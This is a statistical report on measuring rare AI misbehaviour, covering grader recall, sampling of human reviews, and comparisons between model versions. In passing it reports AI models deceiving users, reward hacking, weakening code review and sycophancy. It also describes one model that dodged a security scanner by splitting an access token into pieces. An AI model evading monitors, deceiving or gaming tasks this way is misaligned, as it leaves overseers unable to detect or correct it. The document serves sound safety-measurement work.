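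Even when real cases are available, there may be very few. Some of the monitoring tests for GPT-5.6 Sol contained only two to five true cases. If a monitor caught all five cases in a test, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would still run from 48% to 100%. Recall can also fall between model versions, so developers need to measure it again for each version.

A small company's study of its own product shows how low recall can be. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people review test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automated check that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none. If the defects are independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the check's recall at 13%. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't account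 for the missed defects, because with no flags and no false positives it estimates zero for any recall above zero and is undefined (0/0) for a recall of zero.

The cause was mostly in the system around the grader. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a possible bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for such problems, and 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores. A developer who measured only how well the grader spots problems would have greatly overestimated the whole system's recall.

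### Comparing two detectors

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two detectors and one set of conversations.

Suppose detector A finds 60 deceptions that people confirm, detector B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A caught 30 of B's 50 cases, so its estimated recall is 60%. If its 60 cases are 60% of the total, there are 100 deceptions. The lists contain 80 different cases between them, which leaves 20 that both detectors missed. In general,

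estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

People have to confirm the flags first, because false positives would distort all three numbers.

The method assumes that A is equally likely to catch a deception whether or not B catches it. Detectors with shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 deceptions, 100 of which neither detector can catch. A still catches 60, B still catches 50, and 30 of those are caught by both, so the estimate is still 100, half the true number. A's recall appears to be 60% but is really 30%. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

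Two graders seem likely to share blind spots when they use similar models or the same written definition. Zhang and colleagues' grader did worst on defects that only become apparent across several turns, and a second grader that scored one turn at a time would probably miss the same ones. Detectors that use different evidence are a better choice, though they can cause the opposite error. If one catches mainly false statements and the other mainly destructive commands, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be too high.

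### Stricter graders and human confirmation

The cheapest way to remove false positives is to pass every flag to a second, stricter grader. If that grader has 90% recall and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless conversations it receives, it cuts the 10,009 flags to about 108, of which about 8 are true positives. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

This assumes that the second grader is as accurate on the first one's mistakes as it is on ordinary conversations. It is probably less accurate on them, since something about those conversations already caused one grader to err. If the second grader wrongly flagged 20% of them too, about 2,000 false flags would remain. Running the first grader again would help even less, because it would tend to repeat its own errors.

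Anthropic's classifiers use two stages partly to save computing power. A single classifier that read each request together with its reply was more robust than the original system, but required 50% more computation. In the current system, a lightweight check on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second stage. The first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The final false-positive rate is 0.05%, so the second stage must clear roughly 99 of every 100 harmless exchanges it receives. The whole system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic points out that many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there doesn't lead directly to a refusal. A miss at the first stage is more serious,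 since the second stage never receives that exchange.

A second stage can also separate serious cases from trivial ones. When OpenAI sorted the deception flags for GPT-5 by type, gpt-5-thinking was worse than o3 in only one category, failing to cite sources when instructed to. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

Having people check every flag improves the estimate far more. At one minute each, reading 10,009 flags would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The developer would then know the number of false positives instead of estimating it from a calibration set. With nine confirmed cases and 90% recall, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 in a million, whereas the statistical correction had a margin of 220 in a million. A developer who can't read every flag could read a random sample, but 1,000 of these flags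 would contain only 0.9 true cases on average.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed one harmless flag in 1,000, they would add 10 false cases to the 9 true ones. A second reviewer could recheck the 19 confirmed cases in less than an hour, but that wouldn't recover cases the first reviewer had wrongly dismissed. When a person and a grader disagree, the grader may be the one that is right. When OpenAI had people check the work of its factuality grader, they agreed with it on 75% of claims. The company then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did.

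Even careful review of flagged conversations can't correct for the deceptions the grader missed. Nine confirmed cases imply 10 deceptions if the grader's recall is 90% but 90 if it is 10%, and the flagged conversations would look the same either way.

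## Dividing a limited human-review budget

Suppose a developer has logged 10 million conversations and can afford 2,000 human reviews. A classifier has scored every conversation for signs of deception and flagged the 10,000 with the highest scores. To compare ways of dividing the reviews, assume that 2,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the 9.99 million unflagged ones contain a deception, although the developer doesn't know this. The true total is 3,000, a base rate of 0.03%.

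Uniform sampling gives every conversation the same chance of review, whatever its score. Reviewers would find 0.6 deceptions on average, with a 55% chance of finding none. If they read only the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations, and half of those contain a deception, they would find 1,000. But the developer would learn nothing about the conversations with lower scores.

Two-phase sampling reserves some human reviews for every score level. First, the classifier scores every conversation, which takes little compute. Reviewers then read a random sample from each band of scores, and the developer records the share of each band sampled. If the flagged and unflagged bands each get 1,000 reviews, a flagged conversation has a 1 in 10 chance of review and an unflagged one has a 1 in 9,990 chance.

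Because these chances differ, the raw share of deceptions among the reviewed conversations would greatly exaggerate the base rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this in the same way as importance sampling. Let π be a conversation's chance of review, and let y be 1 if it contains a deception and 0 if it doesn't:

estimated total = sum of y/π over the reviewed conversations

A deception with a 1 in 10 chance of review counts as 10 if it is reviewed and 0 if it isn't, so it adds 1 on average. Dividing the total by 10 million gives the estimated base rate.

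In the example, reviewers find about 200 deceptions among the flagged conversations, which add about 2,000 to the estimated total. Each deception they find among the unflagged conversations adds 9,990. In 90% of runs they find none there, so the estimate is about 2,000, a third too low. In most of the other runs they find one, and the estimate rises to about 12,000, four times the true total.

### Neyman's rule

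The best split between the bands is usually uneven. Under the classical rule, which *TS-Neyman* credits to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, the number of reviews in a band should be proportional to the band's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a band where the answer is always the same needs no reviews.

The flagged band has 10,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the product of the two is 4,000. The unflagged band has a standard deviation of only 0.01 but about 10 million conversations, so its product is about 100,000. Neyman's rule divides reviews in proportion to these products, which gives the unflagged band 1,923 of the 2,000 reviews.

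| Design | Deceptions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Upper limit on unflagged deceptions if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 0.6 | 3,900 | 15,000 |
| 2,000 highest scores | 1,000 | No valid estimate | None below 9.99 million |
| Two bands, 1,000 reviews each | 200 | 3,200 | 30,000 |
| Two bands, Neyman's rule | 16 | 2,300 | 15,600 |

Even the smallest standard error is more than three-quarters of the true total, so none of these designs measures the rate well.

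### The unflagged remainder

The even split measures the flagged band well. If reviewers find deception in 200 of the 1,000 flagged conversations they read, the 95% interval for the total number of deceptions in that band is about 1,760 to 2,260. If they find none in the 1,000 unflagged conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that band's rate at 3 in 1,000. The unflagged band has 9.99 million conversations, so the classifier could have missed about 30,000 deceptions, and its recall could be as low as 6%.

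*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading more flagged conversations can't lower this limit, because the flagged ones would look the same even if every unflagged conversation contained a deception.

They also prove that no method can do much better than randomly sampling the unflagged band. If the band contains no missed cases, any valid method must still review a number of unflagged conversations on the order of the band's size divided by m to certify that there are fewer than m misses. This holds even if the method chooses each conversation based on the previous ones and already has labels for every flagged conversation. Certifying fewer than 1,000 misses here with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 reviews.

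The developer also has to finalize the classifier and its threshold before seeing the audit's results. If reviewers find a missed deception and engineers adjust the classifier to catch similar ones, the developer needs a fresh sample to certify the new version.

### What finer score bands assume

Suppose the developer splits the unflagged conversations into 90,000 near misses, 900,000 with low scores and 9 million with very low scores. The split does not lower the limit by itself, because all the missed deceptions could have very low scores, and 1,000 clean reviews of that band would still allow 27,000 of them.

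The limit falls if the developer assumes that the rate of deception in each band is at most a tenth of the rate in the higher-scoring band above it. Each band is ten times as large as the one above, so no lower band can then contain more deceptions than the near-miss band. If 1,000 reviews of near misses find nothing, that band contains at most 270 deceptions, and all three bands together contain at most 810.

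The limit falls from 30,000 to 810 only because of the tenfold assumption. If the developer assumes only that the rate doesn't rise as scores fall, the limit stays at 30,000. To check the tenfold assumption directly, the developer would have to show that the rate in the lowest band is below 3 in 100,000, which takes 100,000 reviews that find no deception. If the classifier can't recognize deceptions in some language, 5,000 of them could have very low scores, and the developer would still report a limit of 810.

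Finer bands make the estimate more precise when the classifier ranks conversations well. If 900 of the 1,000 missed deceptions score just below the classifier's threshold, 90 score low and 10 score very low, applying Neyman's rule to four bands cuts the standard error from 2,300 to about 700.

But the rule requires each band's standard deviation, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Guessing it from the classifier's scores is risky when the classifier is overconfident. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) tested this approach on 19 question-answering systems, using people's judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with sampling every band in proportion to its size, the effect of score-based allocation on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, almost all the scores in the top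 band were close to 1, so the band got 5 labels instead of 25, although people rejected 23% of its answers.

The same error could be much worse for a rare behavior. If the scores implied a rate of 1 in 900 million in the lowest band, but the true rate was 1 in 900,000, Neyman's rule would assign that band 27 reviews. Even if all 27 were clean, the results would be consistent with up to about 945,000 deceptions in the band.

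For rare behaviors, Neyman's rule with a minimum number of reviews for every band is probably a better starting point than the proportional sampling within score bands that Liu and colleagues recommend. Proportional sampling suits their data, where both answers are common, but here it would give the flagged band 2 of the 2,000 reviews. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates its estimates of the standard deviations as labels come in. It also allows for uncertainty in those estimates, which matters because a band with no cases so far can appear to have no variation.

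Pinterest uses a version without bands to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

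Favoring high scores more strongly helps only up to a point. In a simulation with a 0.5% base rate, selecting in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the squared score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. But using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few violations with low scores got very large weights.

### Finding cases or measuring a rate

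A team that wants to find failures to fix should read the highest-scoring items, which yield about 1,000 deceptions in the example, compared with 16 under Neyman's rule with two bands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how useful a few such cases can be. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw it get around restrictions, in one case by splitting an access token into pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognize it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and replayed a small set of them with new safeguards. It didn't need to know how often the failures occurred to do this, and the share that the safeguards caught in the replay isn't an estimate of their recall in ordinary use.

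Counts from targeted searches can't be treated as rates because nobody knows each case's chance of being found. The evaluation group METR built its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent runs, partly by searching for suspicious scores and for words like "cheating" and "exploit". Of these runs, 103 are unprompted examples of reward hacking, which here means bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints. Dividing 103 by 10,919 gives 0.9%, but that figure depends on the search terms and on how many other runs METR included. METR warns that the frequencies are not a meaningful measure of base rates.

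People reviewed 2,690 of the runs in the collection. The other 8,229 were not flagged, and METR presumes they are harmless but expects about 6% of them to be mislabeled. That is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed natural examples of reward hacking.

User reports have a similar problem. If reports double in a month, the behavior may have become twice as common, or the developer may have made the report button easier to find. Dobi and colleagues found that Pinterest's measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

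One budget can still serve both aims if the developer records how it chose each conversation. Reviewers could read every conversation that users reported and the 1,000 with the highest scores. These conversations have a selection probability (π) of 1, so each deception among them counts once in the estimate. Reviewers could then read a random sample of the remaining conversations to estimate how many deceptions those contain.

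### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels from a random sample to correct a grader's flag rate, loses its advantage when the behavior is rare. Let p be the base rate, r the grader's recall, f its false-positive rate and n the number of human labels. If the grader labels far more conversations than people do, the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reduce at low base rates to about

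human labels alone: p/n

prediction-powered inference: [f + (1 − r)p]/n

The correction is therefore worse than ignoring the grader whenever p is below the false-positive floor, f/r. If the flags in the running example are treated as the grader's labels, f is 0.08%, r is 67% and the floor is 0.12%, four times the base rate. With 2,000 uniformly sampled reviews, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 6,700 deceptions, compared with 3,900 for human labels alone. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), includes a milder example, in which using a weak model of deforestation raised the number of labels needed to reach a conclusion from 35 to 40.

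A tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the grader's labels by a factor λ. For a rare behavior, the best λ is about equal to the grader's precision, and it reduces the variance by a fraction about equal to precision times recall. In the example, the reduction is 20% × 67%, or 13%. But a uniform sample of 2,000 would contain only about two flagged conversations, far too few to estimate λ.

Score bands already capture most of the information in the grader's scores. After Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten bands, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%. With only two bands, flagged and unflagged, the correction has no effect because every conversation in a band has the same machine label.

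Active statistical inference is also a way to choose which conversations people read. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) sets each item's chance of review, π, in proportion to the model's uncertainty about that item. The estimate adds up the machine labels for all items, then adds (human label − machine label)/π for each reviewed item. If π is the same for every item, this is prediction-powered inference. In the paper's best result, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than ordinary sampling.

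For rare behaviors, a confidently wrong classifier brings back the problem of a few enormous weights. If 50 deceptions look so harmless to the classifier that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of review, reviewers will almost certainly miss them all, but finding one would add 100,000 to the estimated total.

*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) limits this problem by mixing in some uniform sampling. If a tenth of the 2,000 reviews are uniform, every conversation has at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of review, so no deception found can count as more than 50,000 in the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) looks for a sampling rule that does no worse than uniform sampling even when the uncertainty scores are poor. This guarantee is weak here because a uniform sample would probably contain no deceptions.

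### Reviewer error and disagreement

All these estimates treat the human label as correct. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the deceptions they read, 1,000 clean reviews of the unflagged band could leave up to about 37,500 misses instead of 30,000. False confirmations distort the estimate more. If reviewers wrongly confirm one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would make about one such mistake in the unflagged sample, adding 9,990 to the estimated total. A second person should therefore check every positive from a low-score band.

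People often disagree about what a model did. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators answered yes-or-no questions about conversations between AI agents. Two annotators gave the same answer 68% of the time, less often than either agreed with the automated scorer. Some disagreements with the scorer arose because it counted an agent's offer to change its proposal at any point, while annotators counted only offers made before the other agent rejected the proposal. Hiring more annotators wouldn't resolve this difference in definition.

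Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, points out that kappa can be very low for rare behaviors even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 1,000 conversations, with two in common. They agree on 98.4% of the conversations, but kappa is only 0.19. Kappa is more informative here because the reviewers agree on just 2 of the 18 conversations that either of them flagged.

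Locating the failure in a long trajectory is harder still. The 22 graduate students who annotated failed agent runs for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) agreed 66.1% of the time on which agent role was responsible and 40.3% of the time on the exact step. In 38.1% of comparisons, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

Trained reviewers can do better on an easier task. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced data scientists whether errors flagged by a grader were real. Their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they read only trajectories with at least one flag, because looking for errors from scratch would have taken longer, so their labels can't be used to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

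### How much people actually read

At one minute each, 2,000 reviews take 33 hours. Pisupati and colleagues report about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer-service agents and 30 for data-science agents, and cite an estimate of two hours for a software-engineering benchmark. At those speeds, 2,000 reviews would take one person between four months and two years of full-time work. Reviews take this long largely because the transcripts are long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words.

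When reading times differ between bands, the best allocation divides each band's share under Neyman's rule by the square root of its average reading time. A band whose trajectories take four times as long to read gets half as many reviews, relative to the other bands, as Neyman's rule alone would give it.

Some projects have models do most of the reading. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, Claude Opus 5 judged 8,600 real coding sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged every case that Opus rated severe. People spot-checked severe cases while refining the instructions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of weakening or evading review. One user accounted for almost half of these cases, so the rate could be very different for another group of users.

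| Source | What models read | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Dobi and colleagues | 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas | A random subsample, to check the labels |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 8,600 coding sessions | Spot checks and a small hand-labeled set |
| METR | Some runs, to find candidates | 2,690 of 10,919 agent runs |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Every step of the agents' trajectories | 225 trajectories with at least one flag |

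OpenAI's account of its long-running model doesn't give the number of trajectories that people or monitors read, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the search was.

### Traffic that nobody may read

Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from reading some conversations. Suppose contracts with business customers forbid human review of 2 million of the 10 million conversations. Those conversations have a π of zero, which weighting can't correct, so the estimate applies only to the other 8 million. If the developer thinks the rate in the excluded traffic could be from zero to three times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate could be from 0.8 to 1.4 times the measured rate. Where the rules allow automated scoring, the developer can also compare how often the classifier flags the excluded and reviewable traffic, though a difference might only reflect more false positives in one of them.

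Public conversations are easier to study but come from people who agreed to share them. Deletion rules also limit how long data can be studied. Pinterest keeps its samples and labels in restricted tables for a limited period, and a developer that does the same with conversations can't check deleted ones for behaviors that someone thinks of later.

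## Comparing model versions while the traffic changes

If a new model version doubled the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior, its developer would need about 24 million fully labeled conversations from each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase. This estimate assumes the traffic stayed the same, but traffic usually changes when a new version comes out.

### How many cases it takes to notice a doubling

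Let N be the number of conversations from each version, and let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new rates. We expect the two counts of events to differ by N(p₂ − p₁). Since the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, the difference has a variance of about N(p₁ + p₂).

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference real when it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For 80% power, the expected difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that cutoff, or 2.8 in all:

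N(p₂ − p₁) = 2.8 × √(N(p₁ + p₂))

N = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

For rates of 1 and 2 per million, N is 23.5 million, or about 24 million. Smaller changes take far more data because the difference is squared:

| New rate per million (old rate = 1) | Conversations per version | Expected events, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 432 million | 432 and 518 |
| 1.5 | 78 million | 78 and 118 |
| 2 | 24 million | 24 and 48 |
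| 3 | 8 million | 8 and 24 |

More data from the old version helps only up to a point, because even a developer who knew the old rate exactly would need about 12 million conversations from the new version to detect a doubling. All these figures assume perfect labels. With a grader that has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, comparing raw flag counts would take about 19 billion conversations per version.

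The normal approximation behind the formula is poor when there are only a few events. An exact test avoids it by looking only at how the events divide between the versions. If both versions have the same rate and the same exposure, each event is equally likely to have come from either one, like a coin toss. Given T events in total, the new version's count therefore follows a binomial distribution with T trials and a probability of ½. (With unequal exposures, the probability is the new version's share of the total exposure.)

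Suppose the old version produced 3 events and the new one 9. The chance of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin is 7.3%, which doubles to 14.6% for a two-sided test, so this threefold increase could easily be luck. With fewer than six events in total, no split can reach the 5% level. If the rate doubles, we expect 72 events in the 24-million design, and at least 45 of them must come from the new version to reach that level.

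### When the traffic changes and the model doesn't

Now suppose that two versions behave identically. Both misbehave once per million chats and 20 times per million agent tasks. When the old version was in use, agent tasks made up 10% of traffic, but by the time the new one has replaced it, they make up 40%. The overall rates per million are

old version: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

new version: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6

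The rate has tripled although the model's behavior hasn't changed. With 24 million cases from each version, the counts would be about 70 and 206. If the two rates were equal, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in a trillion. The test result is correct, because the overall rate did rise, but a developer who blamed the new model would be wrong. More data would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

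Standardization removes this effect by recomputing both versions' rates for one common mix of traffic. Demographers use it to compare death rates in places with younger and older populations. The analyst measures each version's rate in each category, multiplies it by that category's share of the common mix, and adds up the results:

| | With 10% agent tasks | With 40% agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.9 | 8.6 |
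| New version | 2.9 | 8.6 |

The raw comparison sets the top left figure against the bottom right one. Comparing down either column shows no change.

The choice of mix can matter when a new version improves in one category and gets worse in another. If the new version halved the rate in chats to 0.5 per million but raised it in agent tasks to 22, its standardized rate would be 2.65 per million with the old mix, 9% lower than the old version's. With the new mix it would be 9.1, 6% higher. Both results are correct, but the new mix is the better guide to what users will now experience. An analyst should also publish the rates for each category so that readers can apply their own mix.

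Standardizing can also make an estimate much less precise. The old version's 24 million cases include only 2.4 million agent tasks, with about 48 events. Reweighting these cases to the new mix quadruples the weight of the agent tasks and raises the standard error of the old version's rate from 0.35 to 1.2 per million.

### Where standardization fails

A category with no cases from the old version has no old rate to reweight. If the new version can control a web browser and the old one couldn't, no calculation can show how the old one would have behaved on browser tasks. The developer can compare the versions on the uses they share and report the new use separately. Suppose browser tasks make up 5% of the new traffic and produce 50 events per million tasks. They add 2.5 events per million to the total, which is a real increase but doesn't mean the new version handles the old tasks any worse.

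Nearly empty categories are more misleading than empty ones because the standardized rate can still be calculated. If the old version had 10,000 cases in a category and no events, the true rate there could be as high as 300 per million by the rule of three. If that category makes up 10% of the common mix, it could add between 0 and 30 per million to the standardized rate.

Cases can also change within a category. If agent tasks grow from 100 tool calls to 300, the rate per task could triple from 20 to 60 per million even if each call is as safe as before. Finer categories, such as short and long agent tasks, would reveal this change, but each would contain fewer cases.

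Standardizing by category can also remove a real effect of the model from the comparison. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher rate of seriously objectionable actions than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. If that persistence makes its tasks longer, standardizing by length would hide some of the harm it causes. It's safer to define categories by things settled before the model starts work, such as the user's first request.

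### What else changes with a release

| Change | Possible effect on the measured rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | New instructions alter behavior without a new model | Record the prompt version and run both models with the same one |
| Tools | A new tool creates new ways to fail | Compare tasks where both versions had the same tools |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks more bad replies before users see them | Grade replies before the filter acts |
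| Grader | A new grader or definition counts different cases | Grade old logs with the new grader |
| Task length | Longer tasks contain more chances to fail | Report rates per action and per task |
| Choice of model | People with harder or riskier tasks switch first | Assign users to versions at random |
| User adaptation | People trust the model with more, or learn to avoid its failures | Follow the same users for months, with some still on the old version |

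Several of these changes can happen at once. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Fewer harmful replies could therefore reach users even if the model itself had become less safe. Users can also retry blocked prompts on a less capable model, which moves some risky requests into another model's traffic.

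When OpenAI launched GPT-5, an automatic router sent each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based partly on how complex the conversation was. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models. The reasoning model's traffic could therefore change from month to month even if the model and what people asked ChatGPT stayed the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one deployment than between versions, though system-prompt updates may explain some of this.

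Grading old logs again with the new grader is the simplest of these checks. Suppose the old grader flagged 2% of the old version's replies, and the new grader flags 3% of the new version's. If the new grader also flags 3% of the old version's replies, the apparent increase came from the change of grader. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's scores on one set of tests for this reason.

The check works only if the developer kept the old conversations, along with the model's reasoning if the grader uses it. Even then, the comparison may be unfair, because a grader can be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. Changes elsewhere in the measurement process can be harder to undo. OpenAI changed its forecasting process so much before GPT-5.6 that it could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

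### Anthropic's rising disempowerment rates

Anthropic has published a production trend that shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude models might distort people's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person later believed or did. In a severe case of reality distortion, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

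They analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| Type of severe potential | Rate | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
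| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Sharma and colleagues summarize these rates as fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That is true of each type separately, but if no conversation fell into two types, about 1 in 700 would contain at least one. Chance variation in the first rate is about 6% either way, so classifier errors probably matter more. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's, but on a four-level scale that counts it as agreement when one says "moderate" and the other "severe". The classifier found about five times as many moderate cases of reality distortion as severe ones, so if it rated even 5% of truly moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up over a quarter of its severe count.

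Sharma and colleagues measured the trend over time in a different sample, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. They used 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They graded every month's interactions with the same classifier, so a change of grader can't explain the rise.

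But people don't rate conversations at random. By November 2025, about 1 in 20 rated interactions showed mild reality distortion, compared with about 1 in 60 ordinary conversations a month later. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, and the trend among rated interactions could reflect changes in what people choose to rate.

Software development's share of the rated interactions fell, while the six topics with the highest rates all became more common. But rates also rose within those six topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole trend. The mix of conversations within each topic could also have changed. Signs of user vulnerability, such as acute distress or isolation, rose more than any other factor the study tracked. Users might have become more willing to disclose such problems, or vulnerable users might have become more likely to give feedback.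 Sharma and colleagues think it less likely that people's lives became so much harder in a year.

Better models could also produce an apparent rise in disempowerment. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer reasons to click thumbs down, and everything else makes up a larger share of the sample. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the only change had been the loss of thumbs-down ratings unrelated to disempowerment, the measured rate of disempowerment would have risen by about 11%, so a larger rise would need another cause.

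The model itself remains a possible cause, since the sharp rise roughly coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues point out that the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at release, so the releases can't fully explain it. This argument is weaker if people moved to the new models gradually, because the combined rate would then climb gradually even if behavior changed sharply between models. Anthropic also says that sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, has declined across model generations. This is some evidence against the model being the cause, because sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion.

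Correlations between the monthly figures don't show why the disempowerment rate increased, because any two quantities that both rise over the same 14 months will be correlated, whatever caused them to rise. In mental health and psychology, for example, the topic's monthly popularity had a correlation of 0.92 with its disempowerment rate. Anthropic concludes that it can't pinpoint the cause. Comparing old and new models on the same topics in the same month would narrow the possible causes, though the users of each model might still differ.

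### Assigning users at random

Randomized concurrent assignment, which software companies call an A/B test, removes most of these differences. The developer gives some randomly chosen users the old version and others the new one during the same weeks, with the same tools, safeguards and grader. The two groups of users and the tasks they bring then differ only by chance.

OpenAI used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy in gpt-5-main, GPT-5's fast model. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. If both versions served the same mix of free and paid users, the overall reduction must lie between 69% and 75%.

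On a service with 100 million conversations a day, giving each version 1% of the traffic would produce 24 million conversations per version in 24 days. If the new version doubled the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior, its users would experience about 48 events, compared with about 24 for the old version. That many events may be acceptable if the behavior is making a false claim about a software test, but not if it is deleting databases.

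The analysis has to keep users in the groups the developer assigned them to. If people who dislike the new version switch back to the old one, leaving them out would make the groups different again. Conversations from the same person are not independent, so the standard error should come from the variation between users.

Usage can still change after a randomized test begins. People may give a more capable model longer tasks, and any extra failures that result are part of the effect of releasing it, but they aren't evidence that it would do worse on the old tasks.

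OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of traffic from pre-release A/B tests, significantly less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. Randomization protects these comparisons from changes in traffic only if the models were in the same test, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they were.

The design is even less clear for the earlier comparison, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI doesn't say whether both models answered the same conversations, or how it assigned conversations if they didn't, so part of the drop could come from a difference in tasks. Only a large difference in tasks could explain the whole drop. For example, if both models deceived users in 10% of tasks with tools and 1% of the rest, tool tasks would have to make up 42% of o3's conversations and 12%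 of gpt-5-thinking's.

Tests that gave both models the same tasks suggest a real improvement. When a browsing tool was broken, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. On impossible coding tasks, the rates were 47% and 17%. However, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure in similar situations, so these tests may exaggerate how much it improved elsewhere. The evidence supports a reduction in deception, but not the more precise claim that gpt-5-thinking deceives users less than half as often as o3.

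### Testing many behaviors every week

A developer that tests 20 independent behaviors for changes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if none of them has changed. At the 10% level, the chance is 88%, and the expected number of false alarms is two.

OpenAI compared forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, which for rare events gives nearly the same answer as the coin-toss test above. It disclosed that it used the 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests. It named four significant changes, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. If it tracked about 20 behaviors, as Williams and colleagues did, chance alone could account for up to two of the four on average.

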